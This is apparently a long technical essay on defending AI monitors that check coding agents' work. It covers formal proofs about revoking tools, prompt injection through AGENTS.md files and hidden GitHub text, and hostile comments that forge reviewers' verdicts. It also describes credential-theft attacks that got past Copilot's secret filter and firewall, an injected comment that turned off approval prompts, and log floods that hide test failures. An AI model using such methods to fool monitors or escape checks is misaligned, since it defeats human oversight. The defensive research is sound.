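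Dongol uses a proof checker to show that one rule is enough to secure any plan against leaks. The gatekeeper must permanently withdraw every tool that an injected instruction could call, no later than the agent's first read of untrusted text, because withdrawing the tools afterwards leaves a gap. The proof assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the secrets don't affect when the agent obeys it. Under this rule, the company would have to finish everything that needs those tools, including the test run, before the model reads anything from the repository.

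These proofs don't cover the company's monitor as it stands. They are about leaks, and a verdict can be forged without leaking anything. They also exclude agents whose model chooses every call and tools whose replies depend on the request, and a monitor that runs tests typically has both. The comparison still suggests checking whether a model that treated the text only as information could have reached the same verdict.

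### Whether a persuasive false comment counts

In Dongol's framework, the model's assigned task is part of the plan. If the task is to decide whether an email is a meeting request, the reference system also makes that decision and can get it wrong. By extension, if a comment falsely claims that another function has already checked a value, a reviewer that ignores every instruction in the code could still accept the claim. This is evasion under the distinction drawn earlier, which counts a comment as prompt injection only if the reviewer obeys it.

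A code comment can contain both a false claim and an order. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, used hostile comments that claimed a security team had approved the code and told the reviewer not to report the flaw. If a reviewer misses the flaw, repeating the review without the comment can show that the comment mattered, but not whether the claim or the order caused the miss.

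The remedies differ, though. A test that contradicts the comment should correct a model that was only misled by it, but a model following an instruction in the comment may disregard the test. Attacks classed as evasion can also do harm. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that false arguments accompanying a code change persuaded AI reviewers to accept known vulnerabilities.

### Instruction files

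Some files in a repository are written to instruct AI. Developers use AGENTS.md, or CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, to tell coding agents how to build the project and what conventions to follow. The agent loads the file as guidance when it starts work in the folder, so it starts out giving that text more weight than a comment in the code.

In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described a malicious AGENTS.md file, aimed at Codex, found on a customer's computer. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, a website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, Codex changed its own settings and installed the package named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless stand-in for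 the package. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so they would also affect later Codex sessions in other folders.

For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, designed to route the agent's traffic, including the user's login token, through a server they controlled. This worked about 50% of the time. The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the attacks were different, and Help Net Security doesn't give the number of attempts. Forever also sells software that monitors agents. Still, even a much lower success rate would be worrying, because such a file can arrive unnoticed.

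The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. That is reasonable for a developer working on her own project. Codex follows the file only in trusted folders, but Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there.

If the company builds its monitor on Codex or Claude Code and starts it inside the repository, the monitor may load instructions written by the agent it is supposed to check. Dongol's proofs hold only if an attacker can't write to any source the system trusts, and this setup violates that condition before the model has read any code.

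The company should start the monitor in its own empty folder, give it the repository as material to inspect, and confirm that it doesn't load instruction files from folders it visits. The monitor can still read AGENTS.md as it would any other file. If it needs the project's build commands, the operator can take them from a version of the file from before the coding agent started work.

### Hidden instructions on GitHub

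In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues (bug reports and requests), pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but agents receive. Two rounds of filtering by language models and a manual review left 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI systems. Two thirds were projects' notes to their own agents. Most of the others were instructions to contributors' agents about what they could change, or to AI reviewers about what language or format to use.

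Only 43 of the items were attacks, about one in 3.3 million. Nineteen were attempts to steal secrets, 16 were attempts to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight were attempts to forge its verdict. Twenty-four addressed a specific agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attacker must have looked up in the project's files.

This low rate is weak evidence of what a testing monitor will encounter, because the census excluded visible text, source code, agent instruction files, commit messages (the notes attached to saved changes) and anything programs print.

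To test whether the attacks worked, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 against five models. Each model played the kind of agent the attack targeted, with fake tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. The researchers also ran every case with the hidden text removed, and counted a model as obeying only if it attempted the action when the text was present but not when it was removed.

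| Model | Obeyed (of 43) | Gave no answer | Pointed out the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed half of the attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. It obeyed 19% of the 43 attacks overall, but this may understate the problem, because 11 of the attacks were copies of one text that a single account had posted in 11 repositories, and Luna obeyed none of them. If the copies are counted as one attack, Luna obeyed 8 of 33, or 24%.

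The zeros don't rule out occasional failures, because each model had only one try at each attack. Opus never obeyed, but it gave no answer in about half the cases, including six where the researchers had removed the hidden text. For a monitor, that would mean a missing verdict, which might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to prevent an inspection.

### Why cheap models matter

A monitor that reads every change and every log makes so many model calls that operators have a strong reason to use small, fast models. Nakibly and Babo make the same point about agents that run on every new issue. An operator can also use a small model to screen everything and send only suspicious items to a better one. An attack then succeeds if it stops the small model from flagging anything.

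The GitHub census also relied on a model that could obey the text it was checking. Its first filter was Luna, which later proved the most obedient model. Nakibly and Babo had put the hidden text between markers, removed any imitation markers from it, and told Luna never to follow it. But if Luna still ignored a text because of instructions in it, that text never reached the second model or the human reviewers, so the true number of attacks could be somewhat higher.

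Being small doesn't make a model obedient, however. Haiku is Anthropic's small model, and it obeyed none of the attacks while openly identifying 12.

### How code reviewers respond to hostile comments

Thornton tested eight models on 100 short programs, each with one known vulnerability, varying only the comments. With hostile comments, the share of vulnerabilities that the models missed ranged from 5 percentage points lower to 4 points higher than with uncommented code, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This held for commercial models that found about 90% of the vulnerabilities and for a small open model that found 53%.

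Thornton also counts 28 "induced misses", in which a commercial model found a flaw in the uncommented code but missed it when hostile comments were added. Half of them (14) occurred with the standard prompt. The same comparison produced 13 changes in the opposite direction, where the model found a flaw only with the hostile comment present. Thornton ran each case once, so many of these changes could be due to chance. One Java program is better evidence of a real effect, because three models missed its flaw after reading the same comment. Telling the models to distrust all comments reduced the induced misses from 14 to 4.

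Thornton suggests that models resist false comments partly because they can compare the comments with the code. If that's right, the result may not extend to logs, because a log describes past events and the model may have nothing to compare it with.

Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) gives a more mixed result for a system that audits scripts running on the company's network. Cloudflare inserted false safety notices into 100 scripts it knew were malicious or abusive, and showed them to seven models. With 20 notices, one cheap model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%, while another's rose from 65% to 75%. The average for all seven hardly changed. With 1,000 notices, five models caught more of the scripts than with none, apparently because so many reassurances looked suspicious.

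Cloudflare concludes that notices work best when they make up less than 1% of a file. Average detection was 53% for those files, compared with 67% for the original scripts. File size probably explains most of this difference. A handful of notices makes up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models caught 17.6% of the original scripts over 3 megabytes, compared with 94.1% of those under 100 kilobytes. Among files of similar size, adding 20 notices changed detection by at most about seven points, and sometimes increased it.

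Cloudflare recommends removing comments before a review, but Thornton advises against it, because one model's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% when he stripped the hostile comments. That drop is weak evidence that stripping does harm, because the model also scored 89% on code that had never had comments, and Thornton had already found that the difference between 93% and 89% was not significant. Reviewing the code both with and without comments and keeping every finding raised overall detection to 96.1%, at twice the cost. Adding warnings from conventional analysis tools did slightly better, at 96.9%, but Thornton had chosen vulnerabilities that such tools can detect.

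Comments can also make a tool drop a vulnerability it has already found. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) reports that RepoAudit, an AI tool for finding bugs, dropped a genuine finding in one of three runs because of a planted comment. Other tools drop findings or skip whole files when the code contains a marker that exempts it, so the code's author can suppress findings without fooling a model. Codex Security, another tool for finding vulnerabilities, handles this better by treating text in the repository as data and dismissing a finding only on evidence from the source code.

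### Marking untrusted text

*Spotlighting* means marking untrusted text, for example by putting it between special characters or altering its form, and telling the model not to obey marked text. Dongol proves that no such marking guarantees security if the model may respond in the worst possible way, because that model could obey the marked text anyway. How well marking works therefore depends on how reliably the real model ignores marked instructions, which an operator has to measure. Spotlighting has done well against known attacks, but Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve defences, including spotlighting, by adapting their attacks to each one. Most of the twelve were originally reported to stop almost all attacks.

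Gros and Gleave tested presenting untrusted text as the response of a made-up tool, on the theory that models give tool results the least authority. They used seven models and three judging tasks. For each prompt layout, other models searched for text that would fool the judge, and the researchers then tried the best examples on new questions.

Disguising the text as a tool response backfired in 29 of 60 comparisons, making the judge easier to fool. It made the judge harder to fool in only one, and the other 30 were inconclusive. The table shows how often the judge accepted an attack as the right answer to a school maths problem. In the first two columns, the text was in the user's message.

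| Judge | User message | User message, with warning | Tool response | Tool response, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 2% | 60% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75% | 65% | 97% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 36% | 91% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 52% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 26% | 34% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 52% | 36% | 80% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91% | 81% | 100% | 99% |

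An explicit warning that the text might be manipulative helped GPT-5.4 a lot in the user's message, but not in a tool response. Warnings weren't reliable in general. On a task that involved scoring answers from 1 to 10, attacks fooled Sonnet 80% of the time without the warning and 89% with it.

Gros and Gleave suspect that models trust tool results too much because tools were usually right during training. That would be a problem for monitors that run tests, because they receive command output and test logs as genuine tool results. The experiment used invented tools and maths answers, so operators should check whether their own monitor trusts tool results too much. They could compare it with a harness that collects the output and passes it to a separate judging model in a user message with a warning.

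An attack can also produce a false verdict without the judge obeying it. In the scoring task, a program recorded the first score it found in the judge's reply. If the judge quoted a score from the attacker's text before giving its own, the program could record the attacker's score. Taking the last score instead greatly reduced the success of many attacks. A harness can avoid the ambiguity by requiring the judge to put its verdict in a separate field.

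### Detectors that read the same text

A detector tries to recognise an injection and stop the agent before it acts. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWatcher*, begin with the action the agent is about to take and look for the text that led to it. They use attention weights, internal numbers that determine how much each earlier token contributes to a later one. If A(j) is the average weight between token j and the tokens of the action, a window of w tokens starting at position i gets the score

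S(i) = (A(i) + A(i+1) + … + A(i+w−1)) / w.

AgentWatcher takes several of the highest-scoring windows with some surrounding text. A second language model then reads these excerpts, the agent's task and the proposed action, and decides whether the excerpts contain an injection. Its written rules allow instructions that are necessary for the task, so an agent can follow a README without setting off an alarm. If the agent's model doesn't expose its attention weights, another model can supply them.

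On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate from 22% to 1% or less. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell only from 73% to 71%. On a code-completion task, the attack success rate fell from 32–50%, depending on the attack, to 2–3%, with no loss of ordinary performance. Some rival detectors disrupted ordinary tasks much more. PIGuard, for example, cut an agent's success on ordinary web tasks from 99% to 8%.

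The detector is also a language model, and it still reads the hostile text, because AgentWatcher's excerpts are meant to contain the injection. An attacker could write text that both instructs the agent and persuades the detector that the instruction belongs to the task. The benchmark attacks above targeted the agent, so their low success rates don't show how the detector would handle text written to persuade it.

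A detector can still be worth having, because it needs far less power than the agent. It can work without tools or secrets and answer only yes or no, so text that fools it gets past one check but can't make it send a password. The attacker also has to influence two models with different instructions. That is harder than influencing one, though perhaps not much harder if both come from the same family and make similar mistakes. The protection disappears if the operator treats the detector's approval as a reason to give the agent more freedom. (Keeping the deciding model away from the text altogether requires a different design.)

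False alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. In Nakibly and Babo's census, the second, stronger model labelled 1,019 of the items that reached manual review as attacks, but reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. The model also put 11 of the 43 real attacks in a milder category. Searching for typical phrases did no better. Of 123 suspicious items, 116 were false alarms, many of them from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. A company that develops AI agents will have plenty of such text in its own repositories. If its monitor rejects every change that triggers the detector, developers will soon want an exemption for those files, which the coding agent can also write to.

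## Monitors with more privileges than the agents they check

The harm that a hostile build script or an injected instruction can do depends on the monitor's permissions. A coding agent that takes over a monitor with no more privileges than its own gains little beyond a false verdict. Most monitors have many more privileges than that, and their operators usually had a sensible reason for granting each one. Security researchers have studied this arrangement since the 1980s as the *confused deputy* problem.

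### Hardy's compiler

The name comes from Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. It happened in about 1977:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.
2. Staff later made the compiler record which language features customers used, in a statistics file in the same directory. So that it could write this file, they gave it permission to write to any file there.
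3. The directory also contained the company's billing records.
4. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for his debugging output.
5. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to that file. It could, so the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers making the compiler check the file name it receives. Refusing every file outside the customer's directory would break a useful feature. Refusing only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update the check for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct at first, but became unsafe when staff gave the compiler a new permission for a different job.

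The compiler had permissions from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a way to choose between them, but some programs soon needed permissions from more than two sources, and some permissions did not involve files.

Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. A customer who couldn't write to the billing records would have no capability for them, so the compiler wouldn't need to check any names. Hardy worked for the company behind KeyKOS, an operating system built this way, so he had a stake in the idea. But his lesson applies to other systems too. A request should carry the authority needed to fulfil it, so that the program handling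 the request doesn't add its own.

A language model is a harder deputy to protect than the compiler, which could misuse its permission only by writing its output to the wrong file. A model can call any of its tools in response to something it reads, and if it holds two capabilities, it can use the wrong one.

### What the monitor adds to the agent's power

Let A be everything the monitored agent may do and M everything its monitor may do. Let I be the part of M that the artifact can influence, whether through a parser, running code or text. The added danger is

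(M \ A) ∩ I,

which means the things that the monitor may do, the agent may not, and the artifact can bring about.

Suppose the company's coding agent can read one repository and write to one branch of it. For convenience, the company runs the whole monitor under a single account, which has a token for all the company's repositories, access to its password store, and permission to approve changes.

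| Privilege | Agent has it | Monitor has it | How the artifact can influence it | Added danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this repository | Yes | Yes | Code or text | None |
| Write to the agent's branch | Yes | Yes | Code or text | None |
| Write to other repositories | No | Yes | Test code inherits the token | Changes to other teams' software |
| Read the secret store | No | Yes | Test code runs under the same account | Theft of any password in it |
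| Approve this change | No | Yes | A false verdict | A bad change gets in |
| Approve other changes | No | Yes | Test code or injected text | Any waiting change gets in |

The company can remove most of this danger in three steps. It can replace the token with one that can only read this repository. It can remove access to the secret store and give the tests a password for a throwaway database. It can also let a small separate program approve changes, accepting a verdict on one particular change. The artifact can then influence only the approval of its own change. No arrangement of privileges can prevent that, because an inspection is pointless if its result doesn't affect the decision.

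Privileges can also be more dangerous in combination. Suppose the agent can read customer data but has no network connection, while the monitor has a connection but can't read the data. The agent could copy the data into its repository and get the monitor to send it out. So the company has to assess each privilege that only the monitor has (M \ A) together with everything the agent can do.

The monitor may also read things that the coding agent didn't write. If it reads a stranger's bug report or a poisoned library, A has to describe what that stranger is allowed to do. That is usually close to nothing, so almost all of M lies outside A.

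### Why monitors collect privileges

A monitor needs logs to find out what the agent did, and secrets to start a program that depends on a database. It needs a network connection to download libraries and call a language model. It also needs some power to block a change, or its findings would have no effect. But it needs these privileges at different steps, so a company can give each step its own permissions.

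| Privilege | Running the tests | Reading the evidence | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code under inspection | A copy | Read only | Not needed |
| Logs of the agent's earlier actions | Not needed | Read only | Not needed |
| Passwords and keys | Throwaway ones for test services | The language model's key, kept out of the model's reach | A credential for recording the decision |
| Network | A package mirror, during installation | The model's provider | The repository server |
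| Power to approve or block | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |

The tests run the most dangerous material but need the fewest valuable privileges. In practice, they often inherit more privileges than they need, as CodeRabbit's linter did.

A monitor can also become more dangerous without any change to its code, as Hardy's compiler did. A company might start with a monitor that only comments on changes and later let it approve small ones. A sentence in a repository that could previously make the monitor post a misleading comment could then make it approve a change. The company should compare A and M again whenever it gives the monitor a new permission.

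### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes attacks on three widely used AI agents that could access credentials while reading text written by strangers. Guan found the first flaw, then tested other products with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The agents run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a repository.

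Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review is a monitor that checks proposed code changes for security problems. Its software put the title of each pull request directly into the model's prompt, placed no limit on the model's tools, and passed all its environment variables to the process that ran those tools. A hostile title could therefore make the agent run commands and collect a key for Anthropic's models and a GitHub token. The agent reported these as a security finding, which the software posted as a comment on the pull request. A monitor that publishes its findings can leak secrets through them even if the operator blocks every other connection.

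Google's Gemini CLI Action, which helps with bug reports and other issues, posted its own key in a public comment after reading hostile text in an issue.

GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code for issues that people assign to it, had three further protections, and Guan got past them all:

- A filter removed secrets from the environment of the commands the agent ran. Other processes on the same machine kept them, and the commands could read those processes' environments.
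- A scanner looked for credentials in the agent's work before it left the machine, but recognised them only in their usual form.
- A firewall limited outside connections, but it had to allow GitHub, where the agent delivers its work.

This attack exposed four credentials. Somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot, but GitHub's display hid the hostile instructions from that person.

All three vendors confirmed the findings, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated its flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command he had used and updated its documentation, but said the reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Google paid $1,337 and, according to Guan, added protective instructions to the model's prompt.

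GitHub first closed the report, saying it knew of the issue and couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then showed from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and described the problem as an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

These repairs left nearly all the agents' privileges in place. Google's instructions may make the model less likely to obey a stranger, but it still has the same tools. Anthropic's change is a blocklist with one entry, and Guan says another ordinary command would reveal the same secrets, though he didn't attempt a full attack on the repaired version. He recommends allowing only the tools, secrets and network connections that a task requires, as one would for a new employee.

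The attacks show what was possible, but not how many repositories were exposed. By default, GitHub Actions withholds secrets when a change comes from an outsider's copy of a repository. Guan notes that some projects override this setting, but doesn't say how many.

None of the vendors published a security advisory or assigned a CVE number, the standard identifier for a known flaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. In Lyons's *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (2026), Guan said he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version. Users who pin a version keep its flaws until someone tells them to update. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI without patching a separate flaw in how it installs plugins. Existing installations will stay exposed to that flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability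 hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026).

### PromptPwnd and related claims

The security scanning company Aikido had described the same pattern in late 2025 and named it PromptPwnd. Daelman claims in *PromptPwnd* that it affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. He doesn't name them, and says only some of the workflows were confirmed to be exploitable.

Aikido gives the most detail about Google's Gemini CLI repository, where an agent sorted incoming bug reports. The agent had access to several secrets and could edit the reports, so hostile text in a report could make it publish the secrets there. Aikido tested this on a private copy with test credentials, and says Google fixed the flaw within four days of hearing about it.

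According to Daelman, the GitHub versions of Claude Code and Codex run by default only when the person who triggers them already has write permission to the repository. This doesn't reduce M, but it keeps out people whose A is very small. Aikido reports that when a project switches the default off for Claude Code, an outsider who can trigger the agent can almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This was true even when the project kept the outsider's text out of the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. With Codex, a project would also have to make a second setting unsafe. The default offers much less protection against the company's own coding agent, which needs write permission to do its job.

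Other security companies have made related claims:

- SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found flaws in the use of Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex on GitHub. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee counted similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.
- Levi, in *GitLost*, says that an issue posted in an organisation's public repository could make GitHub's Agentic Workflows reveal data from its private ones. Permission to read is therefore a privilege that the company should count.
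- Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes an attack that began with a public issue and ended with permission to edit a whole Google Cloud project. A leaked credentials file and a faulty list of permitted tools made this possible.

### Narrow tokens and separate identities

The company can apply Hardy's lesson by issuing a new token with each inspection request. The token lets the monitor read one version of one repository and expires at the inspection's time limit. If a comment contains an instruction to open another repository, the monitor has no authority to do so, even if the model fails to recognise the comment as hostile.

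The token's narrow scope matters more than its short lifetime, because hostile code can use a token within seconds of finding it. Expiry does help if a thief finds the token in a public log the next day. Aikido also recommends restricting tokens to particular internet addresses, which stops a thief working from another computer but not code running on the monitor's own machine.

Testing and deciding should run under separate accounts with separate credentials. The testing account needs no control over the repository. The deciding program takes only a pass or fail from the monitor and gets the change's identifier from its own record of the request. If it also accepted the identifier from the monitor, a hijacked monitor could use the inspection of one change to approve another.

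The Copilot attack shows why removing a few environment variables before a test isn't enough. If the test code can read another process's memory or environment, it can take that process's credentials. Separate accounts help, and separate machines provide a stronger boundary, which a later section covers.

The model that writes the report also needs to work without access to secrets. It produces free text for people to read, and a program that checks this text for passwords may miss one in an unfamiliar form.

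### Revoking tools with a fence

Another approach lets the monitor keep its tools until it reads something that could turn them against the company. Dongol's first set of proofs, described earlier, showed that this can prevent leaks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the result to harmful actions and applies the same theory to programs that run partly inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor.

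The new property, *relative integrity*, again compares the real system with a reference whose model never obeys untrusted text. For a run r, let T(r) be the trusted inputs, such as the user's task. Let TE(r) be the trusted inputs and the system's effects, in the order they happened. An effect is a tool call that the gatekeeper program allowed. Suppose two runs of the real system have

T(r₁) = T(r₂) but TE(r₁) ≠ TE(r₂).

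In that case, something other than the trusted inputs has changed what the system did. Relative integrity requires that the reference can produce both TE(r₁) and TE(r₂) from the same starting memory, though it may read different untrusted text each time.

In Dongol's example, an agent has to pay an invoice. This definition accepts an injected instruction to change the payee, because the reference would pay the new payee if the invoice named him. An injected instruction to make a second payment is a violation, because no invoice makes the reference pay twice.

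The definition has a similar gap for monitors. An injection that makes a monitor delete a branch violates relative integrity, because inspecting a repository never involves deleting a branch. But an injection that only changes the model's answer from "reject" to "approve" can satisfy the definition, because the reference would also approve a good repository. The property therefore protects the monitor's other privileges but doesn't guarantee an accurate verdict.

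A *fence* is a rule that revokes tools when the agent reads untrusted text. The gatekeeper keeps a set C of tools the agent may use and blocks calls to any others. When the agent reads untrusted text, the gatekeeper removes a set R of tools from C. Dongol proves that the rule from his first paper, which permanently revokes every tool an injected instruction could call, also gives the system relative integrity.

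The proof compares the real system with the reference as both run. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instruction to follow, so both systems do the same thing. After that read, the gatekeeper refuses every injected call. A refused call has no effect, so the reference matches it by doing nothing. The proof relies on the same assumptions as the first paper's proof.

Small changes to the rule can destroy the protection. Dongol tested common defences on small example agents, some of which appear here:

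| Defence | Prevents extra leaks | Prevents extra actions |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke them after reading the text and a secret | No | No |
| Return them while the model still has the old text | No | No |
| Return them only in a fresh session without that text | Yes | Yes |
| Allow calls only with listed arguments | Yes | No |
| Ask the user to approve the next use of a tool | No | No |
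| Ask the user to approve the exact call | Yes | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows matters when a person supervises a monitor. Suppose she approves one comment, and the gatekeeper records only that the monitor may post something. An injected instruction can use up that approval by posting a secret, and the gatekeeper will then refuse the comment she wanted. If she approves the exact text, the monitor can post only that. (In his first paper, Dongol shows that an attacker who can time the messages may still learn something.)

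The agent also must not be able to change the gatekeeper's settings. In 2025 a flaw in GitHub Copilot let a comment in a source file make the agent change a settings file in the project folder. The change turned off approval requests, and the agent then ran a command that would have required approval. Microsoft's code editor now asks the user before the agent edits those settings.

### What a fence costs

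A fence also blocks legitimate calls. In one of Dongol's examples, a bill contains an instruction for a banking agent to pay the attacker as well as the biller. Revoking the payment tool stops both payments. A list of permitted payees lets the agent pay the biller but not the attacker, though an injection could still make it pay a listed biller twice. Dongol writes that a fence "serves no one" if it blocks the replies of an agent that answers customers' emails.

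Dongol's definitions don't measure this loss, because the reference is under the same restrictions. As he noted in the first paper, a gatekeeper that blocks every call is automatically secure. An operator therefore has to measure separately how much work the agent still completes.

If a testing monitor had to run its tests before reading anything, as the fence requires, it couldn't use its command line to investigate anything suspicious it then found in the code. That could be a substantial loss, given how much tools helped the judges in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

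The company could instead revoke only the dangerous part of M \ A. At the first read, it would withdraw the monitor's tokens, passwords and outside network connection, but leave the monitor a command line in a sandbox containing only a copy of the repository. Injected text could still make the monitor run commands there, but those commands would let the agent do little that it couldn't already do. Dongol's theorem doesn't cover this arrangement, because injected text can still trigger a tool call, so the protection depends on the sandbox.

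Sometimes the company can avoid the trade-off by having an ordinary program make a decision. Dongol replayed recorded attempts from Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts to protect an account with an access code. One short input fooled the model in 43 defences, all chosen because the input worked on them. When a program compared the input with the access code instead, it refused the attack and still accepted the right code. A program can also check whether a change has the required test results or whether its author has permission to submit it, so the monitor's model doesn't have to.

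### Whether a weak monitor can stop anything

A company can separately grant the power to observe, to veto and to act, so a monitor with few privileges can still stop a dangerous agent by vetoing actions it has no power to take itself.

A monitor that only observes can read code, logs and results, but it can't stop anything by itself. If it is hijacked, it may still reveal what it has read.

A monitor can veto a change without having write access. The repository server can refuse every change until it receives a pass for that exact version, and the monitor blocks a change by withholding the pass. Dongol's gatekeeper similarly stops injected payments without being able to make a payment, because it can only allow or refuse requests. It also decides whether to allow a read before the text arrives, so hostile text can't influence that decision.

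A hijacked monitor with a veto can block good work, which wastes time but is easy to reverse, or fail to block bad work. If the monitor's pass is enough to merge a change, the company has in effect given it the power to approve changes and should treat its veto accordingly. For important changes, the company can also require approval from a person or from a second monitor that doesn't rely on the first one's results.

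A monitor sometimes needs to act, for example when it sees an agent deleting files. The company can let the monitor suspend that agent through a separate program that accepts no other command. A mistaken suspension delays work until a person restarts the agent. Restoring old files or cancelling credentials can do more damage if the monitor is wrong, so a person should approve the exact action first.

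## Exhausted resources, flooded output and checks that fail open

A monitor can veto a change only if its check finishes. Every inspection uses time, memory, disk space, money and part of the model's context (the amount of text it can take in at once), and some also use a person's attention. The artifact being inspected affects how much of each is needed, so it can stop a check by using one of them up, without exploiting a parser, escaping a sandbox or persuading the model of anything. The verdict then depends on how the operator has decided to treat an unfinished check.

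### What an artifact can use up

| Resource | How an artifact can use it up | What the operator can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tests that never end, text that prolongs the model's reasoning | Minutes per inspection |
| Memory | A small file that expands when a program opens it | Memory per process |
| Disk space | Unpacked archives, logs, temporary files | Space per inspection |
| Model context | Long program output, very large files | Text from each file or test |
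| Money | Anything that makes the model read or write more | Spending per inspection |
| Human attention | Many items that need a person's decision | Items each source can send to people |

The classic example is the *decompression bomb*, a small compressed file that becomes enormous when a program unpacks it. Compression shortens repetition, so a huge file of identical bytes shrinks to a tiny fraction of its size, and an archive can contain further archives. XML, a common text format, has a similar problem because a document can define a name that stands for several copies of another name, which stands for several copies of a third. With k copies at each of n levels, the program reading the document produces kⁿ copies of the final text. ZAP's *Alert Tag*, a list from an open-source web security scanner, calls this exponential entity expansion, or the "billion laughs" attack.

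Scanners use limits on time and data to avoid locking up, but as a result they examine some files only in part or not at all. Danami's *Scanning Limits* describes defaults of two minutes for scanning a ZIP archive and 400 MB of data for each file, including whatever the scanner extracts from it. It warns that certain files can lock up the scanner if there is no time limit.

Long program output is a simpler problem. Writing a program that prints in a loop takes little effort, and a harmless program with detailed logging switched on can also produce too much output by accident. If the harness saves everything, the disk may fill up and other inspections on the same machine may fail. If it passes everything to the model, the log may exceed the model's context or cost a lot to process.

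### What remains of a long log

Truncation means leaving out part of a text that is too long. Suppose the monitor's model can read at most 2,000 lines of a log, and only one line shows that a test failed. The harness can't identify that line, and the program's author controls how many other lines there are and where they appear.

| What the harness keeps | What it is good for | How a long log defeats it |
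|---|---|---|
| The beginning | Installation and start-up errors | The failure comes after the cut |
| The end | Final results and the last error before a crash | More output follows the failure |
| A random sample | A general impression of a repetitive log | Each line becomes less likely to appear |
| A summary by a model | Logs whose important parts vary | The summary costs more and may omit the failure |

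A random sample of 2,000 lines has a 50% chance of including the important line if the log has 4,000 lines, and a 1% chance if it has 200,000. Summarising the log avoids dropping lines at random, but the summarising model has to read the whole log, usually in pieces, and can obey hostile text in it.

An operator may not know that a tool has truncated something. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens text going into and out of language models. A June 2025 version of its *Model Armor overview* stated that detection became less accurate when a text exceeded a filter's limit, "but no error is returned". The limit for detecting prompt injection was 2,000 tokens.

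The harness can avoid most of the damage. It can give each test its own output file with its own limit, so that one test's excess output can't push out another's errors. An ordinary program can search the full log with little compute, and the harness should read the pass or fail result from a channel that the tested code can't write to. The harness should also record when it shortens the log. If the monitor needed the missing part to reach a verdict, the check is incomplete.

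The monitor's earlier findings take up context too. If its software drops the oldest text when the context is full, a flood of output late in an inspection can push out suspicious text the monitor read at the start.

### Unfinished checks that count as passes

When a check doesn't complete, a *fail-open* system lets the work proceed and a *fail-closed* system stops it. A system can fail open without anyone having chosen this. If a program blocks a change only when it finds a reason to, it will pass a change that nobody checked. Five results often end up recorded as a pass:

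- The check ran out of time.
- The checking program crashed.
- The program couldn't read the file.
- The model returned an empty response.
- The tool printed a warning that the harness doesn't count as a finding.

Snyder's *Adds missing clamscan --max-scantime documentation* gives the help text of ClamAV, an open-source virus scanner. According to that text, ClamAV skips files over its size limit and scans over its time limit, which are then "assumed clean". According to a note in openSUSE's version of the manual, ClamAV marks an oversized file as "OK" by default. If the operator changes a setting, ClamAV instead reports the file as "FOUND", the word it also uses for a virus. Open Build Service's copy of the note adds that "FOUND" doesn't imply an infection in this case. Neither result makes clear that part of the file went unchecked.

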